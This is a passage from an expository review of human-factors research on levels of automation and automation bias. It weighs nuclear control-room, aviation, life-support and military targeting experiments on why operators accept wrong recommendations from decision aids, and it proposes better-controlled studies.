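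Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, replied that simplifying the model of the trade-off in some ways and elaborating it in others could address some of Kaber's concerns. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who study nuclear control rooms, agreed with most of Kaber's criticisms but doubted that finer categories would improve the predictions. They suspected that the concept of levels itself was wrong. Kaber defended levels partly because they were convenient and designers had nothing better, but Jamieson and Skraaning thought a model that predicts badly is not very useful to designers.

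They also argued that researchers would never collect enough data for a detailed framework. The number of possible combinations supports their argument. Three levels at each of the four stages give 3⁴ = 81 combinations, and five levels give 625. Each combination might also work differently in a cockpit than in a command post.

Jamieson and Skraaning cited a 2013 report for the US Federal Aviation Administration which found that several airlines had first defined a strict hierarchy of automation levels in their policies. Pilots can switch the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other functions on and off separately, in combinations that do not fit a single ranking. The airlines revised their policies to let pilots choose whatever combination suited the situation.

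Jamieson and Skraaning met the same difficulty in a nuclear simulator, as they recounted in their 2018 slides, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*. Two process experts and a nuclear engineer had classified six realistic scenarios by how automated they were. The researchers later tried to check this classification against records of the plant's automatic devices, measuring how often and how long the devices acted and how often people had to step in. None of the resulting measures matched the experts' classification, and the researchers could justify almost any ranking by choosing a different measure.

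This is a serious objection to a single scale for whole plants or cockpits, but it has less force for the choice between an information aid and a decision aid in a targeting task. A designer deciding whether to add a recommendation to a list of distances can test the list with and without the recommendation, as later vehicle experiments did with their graphs, and doesn't need to place both displays on a universal scale. The objection matters more when such tests are pooled, because a meta-analysis has to assume that moving up one rank means something similar in each experiment.

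### Do students predict what professionals will do?

Jamieson and Skraaning also objected to the evidence behind the meta-analysis because only four of the 18 experiments had participants who were not students. Calhoun and colleagues tested military personnel on a drone-routing task outside their expertise. Cummings and Mitchell tested mainly officers and officer trainees, Metzger and Parasuraman tested air traffic controllers, and Sarter and Schroeder tested airline pilots.

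For routine performance, these four experiments have tau values of −.82, 0, 0 and 1, which average about .05, compared with .66 for the other twelve. More automation thus reliably improved performance in the experiments with students but had no consistent effect in those with other participants. Onnasch and colleagues had found no sign that the type of participant mattered, but they were unlikely to detect a difference with only four such experiments and such scattered results.

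Metzger and Parasuraman's zero is the more informative of the two because they tested 20 controllers. Cummings and Mitchell had only three people per display, so only a very large effect could have been significant. Supporters of the lumberjack effect can fairly point this out, but the same scoring rule produced the averages they rely on.

The four experiments provide even less evidence about the drawbacks of automation. Only Metzger and Parasuraman's has a return-to-manual value, and it is zero. The most alarming result from professionals was how often Sarter and Schroeder's pilots stalled when the advice was inaccurate. The meta-analysis omits that result, and so does Jamieson and Skraaning's table, which they took from it. If the result were included, the evidence from professionals would look much less reassuring, at least for wrong advice.

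### The nuclear control-room experiments

Jamieson and Skraaning's own evidence comes mainly from two 2002 simulator experiments with computer systems that help operators carry out written procedures. They reanalysed the data years later to test specific predictions from the meta-analysis.

In an experiment at a simulator run by the French utility EDF, more automated procedures made routine work more efficient, but the degree of automation had no significant effect on performance after a failure, situation awareness or workload. However, the participants worked alone and did not have to use the system. If each person worked at all three degrees of automation, the reported statistics imply that there were only six participants. Jamieson and Skraaning's summary table lists them as licensed operators, but another slide in the same set describes them as mostly engineers.

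The experiment at Norway's Halden laboratory is a better test of professionals. Jamieson and Skraaning reported it in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019). Eight licensed crews worked in a full-scale simulator, with manual procedures and with three degrees of automation. In each scenario, the crew spent about half an hour testing the reactor's pressure-relief system. One valve stuck open, and the crew was supposed to close another valve to block the leak. Later a fault elsewhere in the plant activated the pressure-relief system, and then the reactor shut down automatically, so the stuck valve caused trouble again.

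More automation did not significantly change how well or how fast the crews responded, or how much workload they reported. Their situation awareness scores rose with the degree of automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that designers should be cautious about applying results from simple tasks to complex work.

Wickens and colleagues welcomed the use of professionals but did not accept the experiment as a proper test of the lumberjack effect. Their main objection was that the valve failed while the aid kept working. A working aid for managing faults might well improve a crew's response to a stuck valve. To test the effect, the researchers would have had to switch the procedure system off or make it suggest a wrong step.

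That objection is right about wrong advice, because the system never recommended anything false and the experiment therefore did not test whether professionals would catch an incorrect recommendation. The objection is less clear-cut for the loss of an aid. The automation could not continue because the open valve left the conditions for the next step unmet, and the crew had to sort out the problem themselves. That is at least partly a return to manual work, although the crew could see why the system had stopped.

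Wickens and colleagues also doubted the measure of situation awareness. After each scenario, operators rated how important various plant measurements had been, and the researchers compared their answers with experts' judgments. Someone can know that the position of a valve is important without knowing whether it is open. In the targeting task, this would be like asking people whether distance to headquarters matters, when they need to know that A3 is 8 km away. By the end of a scenario, operators may also have worked out things they did not know when the valve stuck.

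The crews' opinions fit the lumberjack effect better. With more automation, operators reported worse cooperation with the system and more difficulty staying in control of the procedure. Both effects were significant, and Wickens and colleagues thought Jamieson and Skraaning had given them too little weight. Operators may have disliked the system because it was unfamiliar, so these ratings can't show that their performance suffered. The ratings are still worth following up, especially since a simulator session may not include the rare situation that worries operators.

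Jamieson and Skraaning wrote in their 2019 article that the experiment had no measure of routine performance either, although they had entered a zero for routine performance in their 2018 table. Without that measure, the experiment could test for drawbacks of automation but not for a trade-off between benefits and drawbacks.

Finally, eight crews may have been too few to reveal a difference. When each crew works under two conditions, the average change must be about 1.2 times the standard deviation of the crews' individual changes for a standard test on eight crews to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. The test would be more likely to miss a smaller effect, which could still matter a great deal in a nuclear plant.

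Jamieson and Skraaning defended their conclusions in *The Harder They Fall?* (2020). They added data from two more scenarios in the same series, and the effects on response time and task performance were still far from significant (p = .78 and p = .70). They put the statistical power of this larger analysis at .94, although that figure depends on the assumed effect size. They also thought it unfair to hold their measure of situation awareness to a stricter standard than the meta-analysis, which had counted various kinds of error as indirect measures of situation awareness.

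The extra data make a large effect of automation on those crews unlikely, but they don't solve the problem that the aid never misled anyone. In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), Jamieson and Skraaning argued that defining failure too narrowly or too broadly makes it hard to tell what a model predicts. They used three aviation events to show that failures are often more complicated than an aid suddenly stopping. For example, an automatic system may work as designed but act on data from a faulty sensor. A familiar case for targeting aids is a recommendation that follows correctly from a wrong position.

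A control-room experiment could test that case. The procedure system could receive a false signal that the stuck valve had closed, while other instruments showed that pressure was still falling. Some crews would see only the false reading, and others would also see the system's instruction to go on to the next step. Comparing the two groups would show whether a recommendation makes professionals more likely to miss an error that they have the information to catch.

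## Why a recommendation helps when right and harms when wrong

A correct recommendation helps because an operator who sees "E2-A3" on the screen doesn't have to compare eight pairings in ten seconds. It is harder to explain why the same operator would accept an incorrect "E2-A5" when the map shows that A3 is just as close to the launcher and nearer to headquarters. There are at least six explanations, and each predicts something different about what the operator looks at, remembers or does next.

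| Explanation | What happens when the operator accepts E2-A5 | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Skipped steps | The operator never compares A3 with A5, so the contrary fact never comes up | Most errors disappear if people look at the data first |
| Saved effort | The comparison takes several seconds and usually changes nothing | Errors increase as checks get longer |
| Attention elsewhere | The operator is answering a message in another window | Errors are rare when there is no other task |
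| Discounting | The operator sees that A3 is better but assumes the aid knows more | People can report the contrary fact afterwards |
| Weaker understanding | After approving many pairings, the operator has a poor picture of where the units are | Errors increase as a situation develops, and people struggle when the aid stops |
| Rational reliance | The aid is nearly always right, so the time is better spent on other work | Checking falls as the aid improves and rises with the cost of an error |

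People may skip a check to save effort, to attend to another task, or because relying on a good aid is rational. Several of these reasons can apply at once, and we can't tell from a record of a skipped check which were responsible.

### When skipping the check is sensible

Researchers call people complacent when they check an automatic system too little. In *Attention and Complacency* (2000), Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected that a missed failure does not prove complacency. An operator with several things to watch can't watch them all at once, so even one who divides their attention perfectly will miss some failures. To show complacency, a researcher has to work out how often an ideal operator would check and then show that the real one checked less often.

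Suppose, using invented numbers, that checking a recommendation always reveals an error but loses the operator one point on other work, while accepting a wrong recommendation loses 20 points. If the aid is right 80 percent of the time, skipping a check loses 0.2 × 20 = 4 points on average, which is more than the one point lost by checking, so the operator should always check. If the aid is right 98 percent of the time, skipping a check loses only 0.02 × 20 = 0.4 points on average, so the operator should never check.

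Over 100 recommendations, the operator with the weaker aid accepts no errors but loses 100 points by checking. The operator with the better aid accepts both of its errors but still finishes ahead, losing only 40 points.

Rational reliance can therefore explain why, in the 2007 targeting experiment, each error did more harm when the aid was more reliable. If reliance is rational, people should also start checking again when errors become more serious. If a wrong recommendation loses 100 points, skipping the check loses 2 points on average, even with the more reliable aid.

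However, what is rational for the operator may not be what the commander wants. Manzey's engineering students received €70 for completing the study, and accepting a wrong diagnosis put nobody's life at risk. If they decided that checking wasn't worth the trouble, they may have been right in their own situation, but the stakes are very different for an officer choosing targets.

The argument is also hard to refute, because almost any amount of checking is ideal under some set of costs. A fair test has to fix the costs in advance. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* did this for a flight simulation in which one of several tasks was automated. It assigned a cost to each way of dividing attention, then applied the model to earlier results. People whose automation was constantly and highly reliable monitored at a higher cost, which counts against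 the idea that they had adjusted well to a good system. But in this model the best way to divide attention was the same whatever the automation's reliability, whereas in the example above it depends on reliability. How we judge human operators therefore depends heavily on which model is closer to their real job.

### What people checked before following a wrong diagnosis

Two studies from the Berlin Institute of Technology directly recorded whether students checked an aid's diagnoses. The students ran a simulated life-support system for a space capsule, in which the aid diagnosed faults in the oxygen or nitrogen supply. Tank levels, gas flows and graphs stayed hidden until a student clicked on them, and each then appeared for ten seconds. The researchers knew which readings were needed to confirm or rule out each diagnosis, so they could see whether a student had opened all of them before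 ordering a repair.

In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey analysed results from 23 engineering students. The aid correctly diagnosed 11 faults, gave no alarm for two others and misdiagnosed the last one. The researchers had warned all the students to cross-check the aid, but 74 percent followed the wrong diagnosis.

Manzey and colleagues also ended each of their two experiments with a wrong diagnosis from the aid. In one experiment, 18 of the 42 students with an aid followed the wrong diagnosis. The fault itself was not especially hard, since 13 of the 14 students without an aid diagnosed it correctly.

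| Experiment | Followed the wrong diagnosis | Had not opened every necessary reading | Had opened them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bahner and colleagues | 17 of 23 | About 80% | About 20% |
| Manzey and colleagues, comparison of three aids | 18 of 42 | 7 | 11 |
| Manzey and colleagues, effect of earlier failures | 11 of 88 | 6 | 5 |

Skipped steps account for most of the errors in the study by Bahner and colleagues but fewer than half of those in the two later experiments combined. Part of the difference may come from how much people checked overall. In the comparison of three aids, students opened about 94 percent of the necessary readings while the aid was working properly. When nearly everyone checks, many of the people who make errors will have checked, even if checking helps.

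In the experiment by Bahner and colleagues, students who checked more were less likely to be misled. Those who later caught the wrong diagnosis had opened 89 percent of the relevant readings on the first nine faults, when the aid was right, compared with 49 percent for those who followed the wrong diagnosis. But in the comparison of three aids, students who followed the wrong diagnosis had not opened significantly fewer of the necessary readings than those who rejected it.

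*Misuse of automation*, by Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, describes the same design as the experiment on earlier failures. The two reports probably share data, so they should not count as separate evidence.

### Looking at the contrary reading and missing it

The 11 students who opened every necessary reading and still followed the wrong diagnosis had the contrary fact in front of them. They might have noticed it and discounted it, or looked at it without taking it in.

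Students who caught the error spent longer on each reading than they had on earlier faults, presumably because something didn't fit. Those who followed the wrong diagnosis spent about as long on each reading as they had when the aid was right, which suggests they did not notice that anything was wrong.

Manzey and colleagues tested this further in the experiment with 88 students. They stopped the simulation as soon as a student accepted or rejected the wrong diagnosis, then asked what the student had looked at and what it had shown. Of the five students who had opened everything and followed the aid anyway, four could not report the readings correctly. Only one knew that the readings contradicted the diagnosis, and that student could not give a clear reason for ignoring the contradiction. Of the 77 who rejected the diagnosis, all but four could recall all the necessary readings.

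Three of the students who misreported the readings said that the nitrogen flow had been normal, as the aid's diagnosis implied, when it was much lower. They may never have registered the number, the diagnosis may have shaped how they read it, or they may have read it correctly, forgotten it and later assumed it was what the diagnosis led them to expect. Five people are too few to decide between these possibilities, but the result gives little support to the idea that people usually notice the contrary fact and overrule it.

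A "show data" button also gives no protection if the person opens the window and sees what they expect to see. A display might work better if it put the value the diagnosis predicts beside the actual one, so that the person could see the mismatch without having to remember or calculate anything.

Response times from many decisions could help distinguish between the explanations. *An illustrative guide to expressing cognitive theories using evidence accumulation modelling* discusses a model of how people such as air traffic controllers combine an aid's advice with their own judgment. Such models treat a decision as a race in which evidence for each response builds up until one has enough. If advice reduces the evidence people need before agreeing, they should agree quickly. If it slows the build-up of evidence for the alternative, they should be slow to reject bad advice even when they are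 examining the data.

### Effort and competing tasks

There is some direct evidence that people save effort. In the comparison of three aids, students opened 97.6 percent of the necessary readings when two readings were enough to check a diagnosis and 93.1 percent when they needed three or four. When they also had to intervene in the system to distinguish between two faults, they completed 91.1 percent of the steps. For these most complex faults, the group whose aid would also carry out the repair procedure skipped more steps than the other groups did, most of them interventions.

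These reductions are small. As the session went on, the students opened fewer of the readings that were helpful but not essential, but still opened nearly all the essential ones. That looks more like learning to check efficiently than losing interest.

Agarwal and Moehring (2025) found a less sensible combination in an online fact-checking experiment, where people made less effort when the AI's prediction was confident but also gave its predictions too little weight. Both the effort and rational-reliance explanations predict the reduced effort. People underweighted the predictions mainly because they overestimated the precision of their own information.

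Other results suggest that the problem is not only too much reliance. Munoz Gomez Andrade, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Leaving money on the table*, had 127 people detect signals with and without a diagnostic aid and compared their accuracy with that of an ideal strategy. People always fell short of the ideal, and the gap was largest when the aid was most reliable and the task hardest. They had the most to gain from the aid in those conditions but left much of its help unused.

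A person can underuse an aid and still accept most of its errors. Suppose that an aid is right 95 percent of the time, and that a person accepts 91 percent of its correct advice and rejects 40 percent of its wrong advice. In a task with two options, that person is right on

0.95 × 91 + 0.05 × 40 = 88 percent

of trials, although copying the aid would have given 95 percent. The person accepts six out of ten wrong recommendations and still relies on the aid too little. Whether that matters depends again on how serious those errors are.

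The effort explanation also predicts that people will rely more on an aid when a problem is harder to solve without it. *Transparent systems, opaque results* tested this with an aid that advised people how to avoid collisions between ships. In one experiment, people followed its advice less on harder problems. But the aid was also less reliable on those problems, and the paper attributes the result to this lower reliability, which reduced people's trust. A better test would make the problems harder for people while keeping the aid equally reliable.

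When people have other tasks, competition for their attention is probably an important part of the explanation. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of earlier experiments, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) concluded that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. They found it in experts as well as novices, and simple practice did not remove it. Manzey's students had to log the capsule's carbon dioxide level every minute while they dealt with faults. Those with the most automated aid improved at logging as soon as they got the aid, because it freed some of their attention. The other aided groups improved more slowly, and the unaided group hardly improved at all.

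But wrong advice can do harm even without a competing task. The 2012 version of the targeting task had no communications window, and one of the two groups was still less accurate with wrong advice than with no aid.

People may learn to check automation less without deciding to save effort or weighing the trade-offs. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* (2000) describes a computational model that represents thinking as activity in a network of simple connected units. The model reproduced the basic complacency effect, as well as the effects of task complexity and of returning control to the operator from time to time.

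### Choosing, approving and supervising

People generally remember an answer better when they have produced it themselves, which psychologists call the generation effect. An operator who chooses every pairing might therefore build a better picture of the battlefield than one who approves recommended ones. This explanation fits a developing situation such as a Tomahawk strike, in which sending one missile changes the options for the next target, better than it fits the targeting task. It can't explain much of the loss there, because every trial has a new, unrelated map.

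The life-support experiments suggest that carrying out the work may matter more than choosing it. After losing their aids, students who had carried out the repair procedure themselves kept the oxygen level in range better than before, whether they had received only a diagnosis or also a list of actions to take. Students whose aid had carried out the procedure for them became slightly worse. The researchers combined the diagnosis-only and action-list groups in their statistical test, so it can't show whether the list made a small difference.

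How people understand their role also affects how much they contribute. Saad and Meyer (2025), in *Context-Based Human Influence and Causal Responsibility for Assisted Decision-Making*, tested 400 people in a signal-detection task. People tended to contribute less to the outcome when they only supervised automation that made the decisions than when the automation advised them.

No explanation based on missing information fully accounts for this result. People may examine the same data less critically when they think of the decision as the machine's rather than their own. However, contributing less is harmful only if the person would have improved the outcome. A supervisor who leaves a highly accurate machine alone may be doing the job well, so an overall measure of contribution should be reported with separate scores for correct and incorrect decisions.

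The finding is a reason not to apply the targeting results directly to a weapon that fires unless someone objects. The artillery aids and the Tomahawk matrix gave advice, and a person had to choose before anything happened. Someone who supervises automatic firing has a different role and may do even less independent checking.

Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke, in *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?*, argue that many tools meant to support people's thinking end up replacing it. Asking people to decide before they see a tool's answer may make them think, but they still have to interpret the machine's separate analysis. Holmberg and colleagues suggest adding deliberate friction, for example with a tool that asks the user questions. They also describe a less automated alternative that presents evidence for and against several possibilities without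 choosing one.

In the targeting task, such a tool might show "A3: 12 km from launcher, 8 km from headquarters" beside the same figures for A5 and let the operator draw the conclusion. This is close to an information aid. The argument is plausible, but the paper reports no experiment. Srivastava and Feigh's participants made a first decision before they saw any advice, yet still accepted a large share of the wrong recommendations. Holmberg and colleagues also accept that high automation may be better when time is critical, as it is for an operator with ten seconds.

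### Ranking, rare errors and missing facts

In the targeting and Tomahawk experiments, aids misled people even when the alternatives were visible. In the 2007 experiment, wrong advice lowered accuracy even when the aid only ranked the pairings. The Tomahawk students saw every candidate missile and its deadline, but more of them answered wrongly when the black circle was beside the wrong missile.

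A likely reason is that ranking lets people stop reading after the first line. To find the best line in an unsorted list, a person has to compare several. The top line of a ranked list is supposed to be the best, so someone in a hurry can act on it without reading the others, even though they are still on the screen.

If this explanation is right, a ranked list should do about as much harm as a single recommendation, because people ignore everything below the list's first line. The results for the three decision aids of 2007 fit that prediction, but the sample was too small to rule out moderate differences between them. The Tomahawk evidence is weaker still, because there are doubts about its statistics and no group received the intelligence report without the circles. Eye tracking would test the explanation better by showing how often people look below the top line when it is wrong.

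The results on rare errors are less consistent. Rovira and colleagues found that each error did more harm when the aid was 80 percent reliable than when it was 60 percent reliable. In Manzey's second experiment, a longer run of correct diagnoses did not make people more likely to accept an error. Among students who had never seen the aid fail, 6 of 22 followed the wrong diagnosis after 5 correct ones, and 3 of 22 did after 20.

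A simple rational learner would have done the opposite and checked less after the longer run of correct diagnoses. A learner who starts with no opinion and uses a standard rule for estimating chances from experience would put the risk of a wrong diagnosis at 1 in 7 after 5 correct ones and 1 in 22 after 20. With 22 students in each group, the experiment could easily have missed such a drop in checking, and everyone had already seen correct diagnoses in training.

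Students who saw the aid fail early were less likely to accept its last wrong diagnosis, apparently because they checked more. On later faults, they opened 97.4 percent of the necessary readings, compared with 92.0 percent for students who had not seen a failure. Their trust gradually recovered as the aid got further diagnoses right, but they kept checking, so trust ratings are a poor substitute for a record of what people do.

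The kind of failure people experience in training also matters. Half of Bahner and colleagues' students trained with an aid that gave no alarm for two of ten faults. These students later checked the system more during quiet periods, and 18 percent missed the next fault without an alarm, compared with 80 percent of the others. But they followed the wrong diagnosis about as often as the others. They had learned that the alarm could fail but still trusted the diagnosis. By the same logic, practice with a broken data link might not teach a missile operator to doubt a ranking.

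The two military aids also failed in different ways. The artillery aid made a mistake that people could find by checking the map, while the Tomahawk algorithm lacked the intelligence report. The students with the Tomahawk matrix had heard that report before they chose, so they already had the information, but they may not have worked out what it meant for each missile. Discounting is also more plausible in the Tomahawk task than in the life-support task, because a student could reasonably have assumed that the algorithm used the report too. In the life-support task, the readings plainly contradicted the diagnosis, just as the map contradicted the artillery aid's recommendation. The Berlin results are therefore a better guide to why people accept a wrong pairing than to why they follow an algorithm that is missing a fact.

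Because of this difference, a note saying "intelligence reports not included" should help the Tomahawk operator but do little for the artillery operator, a prediction researchers could test.

### Giving both aids the same mistake

In all six explanations, a wrong recommendation does more harm than wrong information because of how people respond to recommendations. A simpler possibility is that the errors in the recommendations were more misleading. A wrong recommendation always points to a wrong answer, while many of the wrong numbers in a list make no difference to the answer.

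Manzey's comparison of three aids comes closest to holding the error constant, because every aid gave the same wrong diagnosis of the same fault. Six of 14 students followed the diagnosis when the aid gave nothing else, 7 of 14 when it also recommended actions, and 5 of 14 when it would also carry them out. On these figures, adding a recommendation did not clearly make people more likely to accept the error.

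That supports the simpler explanation, but only weakly. The difference between 6 and 7 out of 14 has a margin of error of about 37 percentage points either way, so a large effect could have gone unnoticed. Also, the diagnosis-only aid already gave students the main conclusion, which made it more like an aid that identifies the launcher as the most dangerous target than one that lists distances. Once a student accepted the diagnosis, the repair followed from it, much as the pilot's response follows from knowing where the ice is.

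A better experiment would put the mistake in the data that both kinds of aid use. Suppose the data wrongly place A3 at 18 km from the launcher instead of 12 km. Anyone who applies the rules to the list of distances will choose E2-A5, and a decision aid using the same data will recommend it. The map still shows A3 in its true position, as far from the launcher as A5, so a careful person can catch the error with either aid.

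One group would see the list, another the list with the recommendation, and a third the recommendation alone. Comparing the first two groups matters most because they differ only in whether they see the recommendation. The 2025 vehicle experiment came close to this design, but its published averages combine trials with correct and incorrect advice.

The researchers would also have to make the error equally easy to find on each display. They could tell other people that each display contains a mistake, time their searches, and keep only the maps on which the times are similar across displays. In the main experiment, participants would click to reveal the true distances and answer questions immediately after the wrong-advice trial, as the life-support students did. The answers would distinguish three groups: people who did not look, people who looked but did not notice the conflict, and people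 who noticed it but trusted the aid anyway.

If each person encountered only one error, late in the session, the experiment would need about 93 people per group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 30 to 50 percent in the share of people misled. To have the same chance of detecting a rise from 30 to 40 percent, it would need about 356 per group. More errors per person would reduce these numbers, but people would then learn that the aid could fail, and the results would apply less well to rare errors.

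If the list alone misled as many people as the list with the recommendation, the 2007 result would probably be due to the errors chosen for the study. If adding the recommendation misled more people, that would be good evidence that it changes how people use the same information. Even equal results would not mean the two aids are equally safe in use, because a decision aid can also rank the pairings wrongly when every distance is correct, which an unranked list cannot do.
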